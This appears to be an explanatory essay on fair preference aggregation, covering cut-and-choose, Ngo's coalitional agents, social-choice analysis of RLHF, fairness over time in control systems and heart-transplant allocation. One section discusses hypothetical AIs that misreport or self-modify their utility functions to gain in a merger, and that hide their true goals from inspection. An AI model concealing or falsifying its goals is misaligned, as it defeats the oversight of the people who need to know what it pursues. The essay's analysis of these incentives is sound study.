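Cut-and-choose is a better procedure for dividing a cake. Alice cuts it into two pieces and Bob chooses one. If she makes the pieces equally valuable to her, she gets half by her own standards, and Bob gets at least half by his. Neither has to reveal their preferences to the other. If both care only about how much cake they get, they end up with equal shares, a division that no weighted sum ranks above all others in Ngo's linear example.

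Cut-and-choose guarantees each person half the cake by their own standards, but Alice, who cuts, can gain more if she knows Bob's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is plain, and she likes both equally, while Bob wants only the chocolate. If she separates the two halves, Bob takes the chocolate and both are satisfied. But she can instead put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob then takes the first piece, and she keeps nearly three-quarters of the cake.

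Ngo concludes from such procedures that agents that can't verify each other's honesty should not try to build a joint utility function, because each has a reason to misreport its own. They should instead bargain over how to make decisions and pick a procedure in which each does best by following the rules. Bargaining over outcomes would require them to anticipate every situation, whereas a procedure can also handle problems nobody foresaw. Ngo thinks standard bargaining solutions such as Nash's could in principle guide the choice of procedure.

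Ngo suggests different procedures for different parts of a decision. Members could settle the group's beliefs through a prediction market, where they buy and sell claims about what will happen. They could bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and receive its reward, which should discourage them from overstating the plan's value. They could vote on the group's values, because no later event can prove a value right or wrong, as it can a forecast. Ngo calls a group organised like this a coalitional agent.

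Such a group gives each member some lasting control, which a fixed weight does not. But it is harder to predict, because a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. Members also might not always follow the rules. One commenter pointed out that a member might overbid in one auction to mislead the others and gain more later. An auction also favours members with more to spend, so the group would still have to decide how much each should start with, which is as contentious as choosing weights.

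### Checking what others really want

People usually can't inspect each other's minds, but artificial agents might be able to. If Alice and Bob were AIs that could read each other's utility functions, they could build an agent that maximised the weighted sum of the true ones. Ngo objected that the earlier proposal for two AIs to monitor the construction of their successors would allow this only if the AIs' goals were readable.

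Ngo later added that individuals would still have an incentive to lie even if their utility functions could be inspected. Alice could claim that y is worth only 0.2 to her, then change herself to make the claim true. An inspection would confirm it, and the merged agent would choose x. The original Alice would get what she wanted, but the new Alice might care too little about options like y in later decisions.

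A commenter answered that the merger should depend on each AI's original goals. The two sides could work these out from records of how each AI was trained, and a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess using its own knowledge and simulations. Ngo doubted this because, when two agents are equally intelligent, the one trying to hide its goals is as capable as the one trying to find them. Looking at how an AI behaved when it was less capable might not help either, because it is hard to tell a sincere change of goals from an improvement at hiding them.

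The commenter replied that AIs might develop a way to reveal their goals to each other, provided the other side did the same. AIs that could do this could reach better agreements than those that had to guard against lies. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of birds set off a radar warning, the spies could tell their own side that no attack was under way.

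This is a good reason for two AIs to want verification, but it doesn't show that they could achieve it. If they could, the case for procedures like random dictatorship would be much weaker, although Alice and Bob would still have to choose the weights.

Easy verification might also disadvantage anyone whose goals are hard to state. Ngo gives the example of a small council that decides how the world develops advanced AI. A dictator could bargain for a seat in exchange for joining, while a democracy might be deeply divided over giving its current leader so much power. A commenter worried that people would feel pressure to simplify their goals to join a powerful coalition before they fully understood what they wanted. Ngo thought that most agents don't want their goals to become much simpler, so they have a strong reason to cooperate in resisting that pressure.

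## Fairness in decision systems that act for many people

Companies that train language models already merge many people's preferences without asking anyone for a utility function. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and the company trains the model on the pooled choices. Researchers are also designing systems that allocate buses, electricity and donor hearts. All of these systems need a rule for combining people's interests, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

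### How training on ratings merges the raters

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the steps. Developers first collect comparisons. They then fit a reward function, which gives each answer a single score, r. They look for the scores that best predict the raters' choices, assuming that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

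P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same score, and about a 73% chance if its score is 1 higher. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula suits one person whose choices are slightly erratic. When developers fit it to many people, they treat disagreement between them as the same kind of noise. Suppose 51% of raters always prefer A and 49% always prefer B. The best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is ln(51/49), or about 0.04, which is also what a single, almost indifferent rater would produce.

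How much the 49% lose depends on the final step. Without the penalty, the model always gives A. With it, training multiplies the model's original ratio of A to B by e^(0.04*s), where *s* increases as the penalty weakens. If the model originally gave each answer half the time, the minority's answer, B, appears 49% of the time at *s* = 1, the same share as under the Nash solution. It appears 40% of the time at *s* = 10 and less than 2% at *s* = 100.

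With three answers, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 51% of raters rank A first, B second and C last, while the other 49% rank B first, C second and A last. Suppose also that raters see each pair equally often.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B gets the highest reward. The fitted rewards imply that 67% of raters would choose B over A, when only 49% would. The Borda count, an old voting rule, ranks options by their average wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, applied an older result to RLHF that explains why the fitted rewards follow this ranking. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, the best fit must predict each answer's average win rate correctly, because otherwise raising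 or lowering its reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards put the answers in Borda order.

B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and that critics think it rewards blandness. But if raters had never seen C, A would have won. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so the rewards can depend on how many copies the developers included.

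Some developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the rewards. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like data cleaning. A wins both of its contests by majority, so it now comes first, and the 49% get their least favourite answer.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences, and warns that training may serve a majority while ignoring a minority. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward predicted 56.2% of the best-served group's choices and 40.3% of the worst-served group's. Fitting separate rewards to clusters of similar preferences narrowed the gap from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The simulation is weak evidence about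 majorities because the groups were equal in size, with 20 raters each.

### What comparisons hide about strength of preference

A developer who cared only about average utility could still choose badly, because a rater's comparison of two options does not record how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss, assuming that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

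Suppose a fifth of raters get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from each of many other answers. The remaining four-fifths get 0 from A and 0.1 from each of the others. Each rater chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own utilities, with a parameter β multiplying the difference in utility. At β = 5, raters in the first group choose A over another answer 99.3% of the time, but raters in the second group choose the other answer over A only 62% of the time.

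A and every other answer therefore win almost exactly half of their comparisons, even though A has an average utility of 0.2 and the others have 0.08. If the minority were very slightly smaller, all the win rates would be exactly 50%, and no amount of data could distinguish A from the rest.

Gölz and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that, if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

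(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because a rater who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this bound. It chooses a lottery over answers that no other permitted lottery would beat in more than half of comparisons. The name refers to Nash's equilibrium in games, not to his bargaining solution. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, a distortion of about 6.4 at β = 5, even if the model can move freely from its earlier behaviour. If it can't, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

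In the exponential case, most comparisons involve a popular answer, C, that the trained model can rarely give. Fitting the rewards to predict those comparisons well makes them predict the rare ones between A and B poorly. B, which a tiny minority loves, gets a higher reward than A, which the large majority likes a little. The model then gives B almost every time, so pooling comparisons does not always favour the majority.

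More information about the raters can remove the loss. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models developers who also record how long raters take to choose, which helps reveal how strongly they feel. With enough data, distortion falls to one, the lowest possible value for a single choice made for everyone. But this only means that the average is as high as possible. The 49% can still get nothing, as Bob did when Alice and Carol both wanted Cardiff.

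#### Giving different groups different answers

A language model can treat different people differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a method for people who belong to several groups at once, such as parents who work from home. The method keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. After each comparison, it updates the lottery and weight of every group the rater belongs to. A new user gets a mixture of their groups' lotteries. Brodkey and colleagues prove that every group with enough data gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning offers only to the whole population.

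Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each training method used only one simulated comparison per person, and they measured the results with other people's ratings. They compared the result for each of six groups with the best single lottery for that group and recorded the worst of the six.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffees | Worst-group distortion, AI-rated answers |
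|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, one lottery for all | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Their method with one lottery for all | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The last column comes from a test in which a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Two of the explanations were false, which partly explains why choosing at random did so badly. With the coffees, the worst-served group did better under random choice than under either method that learned one lottery for everyone. Those methods raised the population average by lowering the average for several groups.

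This is good evidence for personalising answers when tastes differ by group. But the method succeeds by not fully merging people's preferences, so it can't resolve cases that require a single decision, such as which of two patients gets a kidney. Its guarantee also concerns a group's average, so someone with unusual tastes for their group may still do badly.

### Remembering who has already benefited

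Machina's mother had to remember one coin toss, but an agent that shares something out every day may have to remember much more. Suppose it hands out one treat a day and maximises the product of Alice's and Bob's totals. If Alice has had three treats and Bob one, giving the next to Bob makes the product 3 × 2 = 6, while giving it to Alice makes it 4 × 1 = 4. If Bob has had three and Alice one, Alice should get the next. The agent therefore can't choose correctly without knowing the totals. An agent that maximises the sum of the totals doesn't need to know them, since the sum will be 5 whoever gets the treat.

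A decision problem is Markovian if the current situation contains everything the agent needs to know. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) points out that fairness often depends on history, so an agent that considers only the current situation may be unable to act fairly. The paper also argues that fairness often matters during the process as well as at its end. For example, a clinic could treat two patients equally over a whole year but still make one of them wait until December.

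One solution is to make the running totals part of the situation. But the totals keep growing, so the agent has to learn what to do in more and more situations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes letting past benefits fade. For example, the agent could multiply each total by 0.9 every day before adding that day's treat, so even someone who got every treat would never have a total above 10. The drawback is that a treat from a month ago counts for only about 4% of a new one, so old unfairness eventually disappears from the totals.

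The agent must also decide whether to judge each day separately or the whole period together, and whether to judge expected or actual results. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang et al., 2026) illustrates this with an unpleasant task that two people, Alice and Bob, must do twice. Doing it alone is a burden of 10, while sharing it is a burden of 8 for each person. In the version below, the agent tries to minimize the higher of Alice's and Bob's burdens, so lower scores are better.

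| Plan | Each time, expected costs | Each time, actual costs | Whole period, expected costs | Whole period, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Alice first, then Bob | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a new coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss once to decide who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Sharing looks best only in the second column, and by the end it costs everyone 16 instead of 10. The columns for expected costs show no problem with a new toss each time, although half the time it gives one person both tasks. The last column shows this problem, which the agent can avoid by remembering who did the first task. An agent that minimised total cost would not distinguish between the three plans without sharing, because each has a total of 20.

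### The sum, the minimum and the Nash product in simulations

Hall and colleagues also compare the rules in simulated public services. In one simulation, a server divides its transmitting power among three people watching videos. Maximising the sum of their frame rates gives most or all of the power to whoever can use it most efficiently. Maximising the Nash product gives everyone equal power, as long as nobody already has a perfect picture. Maximising the lowest frame rate gives extra power to people with poor connections until the frame rates are as equal as possible. Equal power and equal frame rates could both be called fair, but someone with a poor connection gets a lower frame rate under equal power.

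In another simulation, a city and a suburb share four spare buses for a week. Demand in the city varies from day to day, and the operator measures the waiting time that the spare buses save in each area. Maximising the total saving sends more buses to the city, where they save more time. Maximising the lower of the two areas' savings narrows the gap, but how much depends on when the operator applies the rule. If the operator plans for equal expected savings, the two areas save nearly equal amounts of time in a typical week but very different amounts in a week when city demand is high every day. If it tracks the savings as they occur, it can compensate the area that is behind, and the final gap is much smaller in both weeks. Requiring equal savings every day leaves both areas with smaller savings over the week than they could have had.

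The third simulation shows how a fair plan can lead to an unfair result. A controller manages household batteries and electricity use by planning several hours ahead, carrying out the first step, then planning again. Hall and colleagues simulated a six-hour reduction in the capacity of a line serving three households. Under the sum, the initial plans left almost the whole burden on those households, whereas under the Nash product and the rule for protecting the worst-off, they spread it across everyone. But when the controller ran, the hardest-hit household bore an even larger burden under the rule for protecting the worst-off than under the sum. Total costs under that rule were 13% higher than under the sum, compared with 4% higher under the Nash product.

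A controller can plan to deny a household electricity now and make up for it later. If it replaces the plan every hour, it may never make up for it. Alice and Bob faced a similar problem when their agent abandoned a fair plan after a coin toss, but the household's problem can arise without a chance event.

Averages can also hide unfairness when researchers compare algorithms. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, consider problems such as planning a drone's route for a regulator who wants safety and a company that wants low costs. Researchers usually score the proposed routes for each party and average the scores, so 0.9 and 0.3 get the same result as 0.6 and 0.6. Zhao and colleagues instead multiply the scores, which gives 0.27 for the first pair and 0.36 for the second, and add a penalty for proposals that either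 party would find unacceptable.

Measuring only inequality would be no better. Hall and colleagues note that costs of 3 for each of two people score better on the Gini index than costs of 1 and 2, although both people are worse off.

### Averaging opinions about heart transplants

In the United States, officials are reviewing the rules for allocating donor hearts. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities what the system should achieve. Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should come first. The researchers instead asked participants to compare the overall results of two policies, because people may know what they want from the system without knowing which ranking rule would achieve it.

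One question asked respondents to choose between an option that gained 9.7 years of life per donor and one that gained 10.4. The second option also had better survival on the waiting list, but it gave fewer transplants to people from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could also answer that the choice was too close to call.

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each respondent values a policy by a weighted sum of six outcomes. Each answer rules out some sets of weights, because the option a respondent prefers must have a weighted total at least as high as the other's. A program chooses each question to rule out as many of the remaining sets as it can, and it needed about 40 questions per person. The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of answers to ten further questions per person, or 80% when answers that were too close to call were excluded. Language models that also read respondents'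 written explanations did no better.

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a policy to maximise the result. They tested it in a simulation based on patients and donors from April to December 2019.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | Most life years first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
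| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The trained policy does better than the current one on every measure except distance. On the averaged utility function, it scores 95% of what a planner who knew the future could have achieved, compared with 66% for the current policy and 92% for a policy that always chooses the patient who would gain the most life years.

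These percentages depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point. The current policy scores 0.308, the trained policy 0.441 and the planner 0.466. If every score were 1 higher, the current policy would achieve 89% of the best possible score and the trained policy 98%.

Averaging the weights is the same as adding up the respondents' utilities, and Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a common scale. They mention two, one where each person's weights add up to 1 and one where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years, and another cares equally about life years and survival on the waiting list. On the first scale, life years get 75% of the average weight. On the second, the respondent who cares about both has weights of about 0.71 each instead of 0.5, so life years get only 71%. The second scale therefore gives more influence to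 people who care about several things, and neither scale measures how much someone cares about transplant policy as a whole.

Respondents also disagree more than the average weights show. Patients who are hard to match, because of their blood type or antibodies, get an average weight of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a few respondents must care about these patients far more than most do. Someone who cared only about life years would prefer the policy that puts life years first to the trained one. Zilberstein and colleagues note that other ways of combining the weights could be fairer or harder to manipulate.

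More fundamentally, the sum contains the opinions of 26 respondents, not the interests of patients waiting for a heart. Disadvantaged patients do better under the trained policy because the respondents wanted them to. If the respondents had been indifferent to these patients, the same method would have given their transplant rates no weight. The study shows convincingly that a policy can follow stated priorities closely, but a hospital would need other grounds for adopting these particular priorities.

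### A checklist for judging such systems

Someone who wants to know whether a system treats people fairly can start with five questions.

1. Whose utilities does it count? The raters may differ from the users, and the people affected may include neither. Developers also decide whose opinions to spend money on collecting. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats this as a separate choice from how the finished model should serve different people. A fair formula can't make up for a group that nobody asked.

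2. Which scale and which weights does it use? *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) writes the value of a language model as a weighted sum with an explicit weight for each person, which ordinary RLHF does not do. Hall and colleagues advise designers to choose a rule that needs only the comparisons they can defend, and to publish those comparisons along with the weights. If a small change of scale reverses an important decision, the designers need a good reason for the scale.

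3. What is the disagreement point? For a public service, it might be the basic service people would get anyway. When a grid operator has to limit how much solar power households supply, it could start from each household generating nothing, or from each generating only what it uses itself. The Nash product can favour different households in the two cases. A plain sum needs no disagreement point, but someone should still check whether it leaves anyone worse off than they would be without the system.

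4. Does it aim for fair chances or fair outcomes? A report of average results for each group can't answer this. If the system claims to offer fair chances, its operators should be able to show what chance each person had before the decision. If it claims to produce fair outcomes, they should show how the worst-off people actually fared, including in unusual weeks.

5. Over what period does it judge fairness? *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) distinguishes between applying the Nash product at each step and applying it to the benefits people have accumulated. The operators should say how long the system remembers past benefits and what happens when someone joins late. They should also compare what people received with what the system planned to give them.
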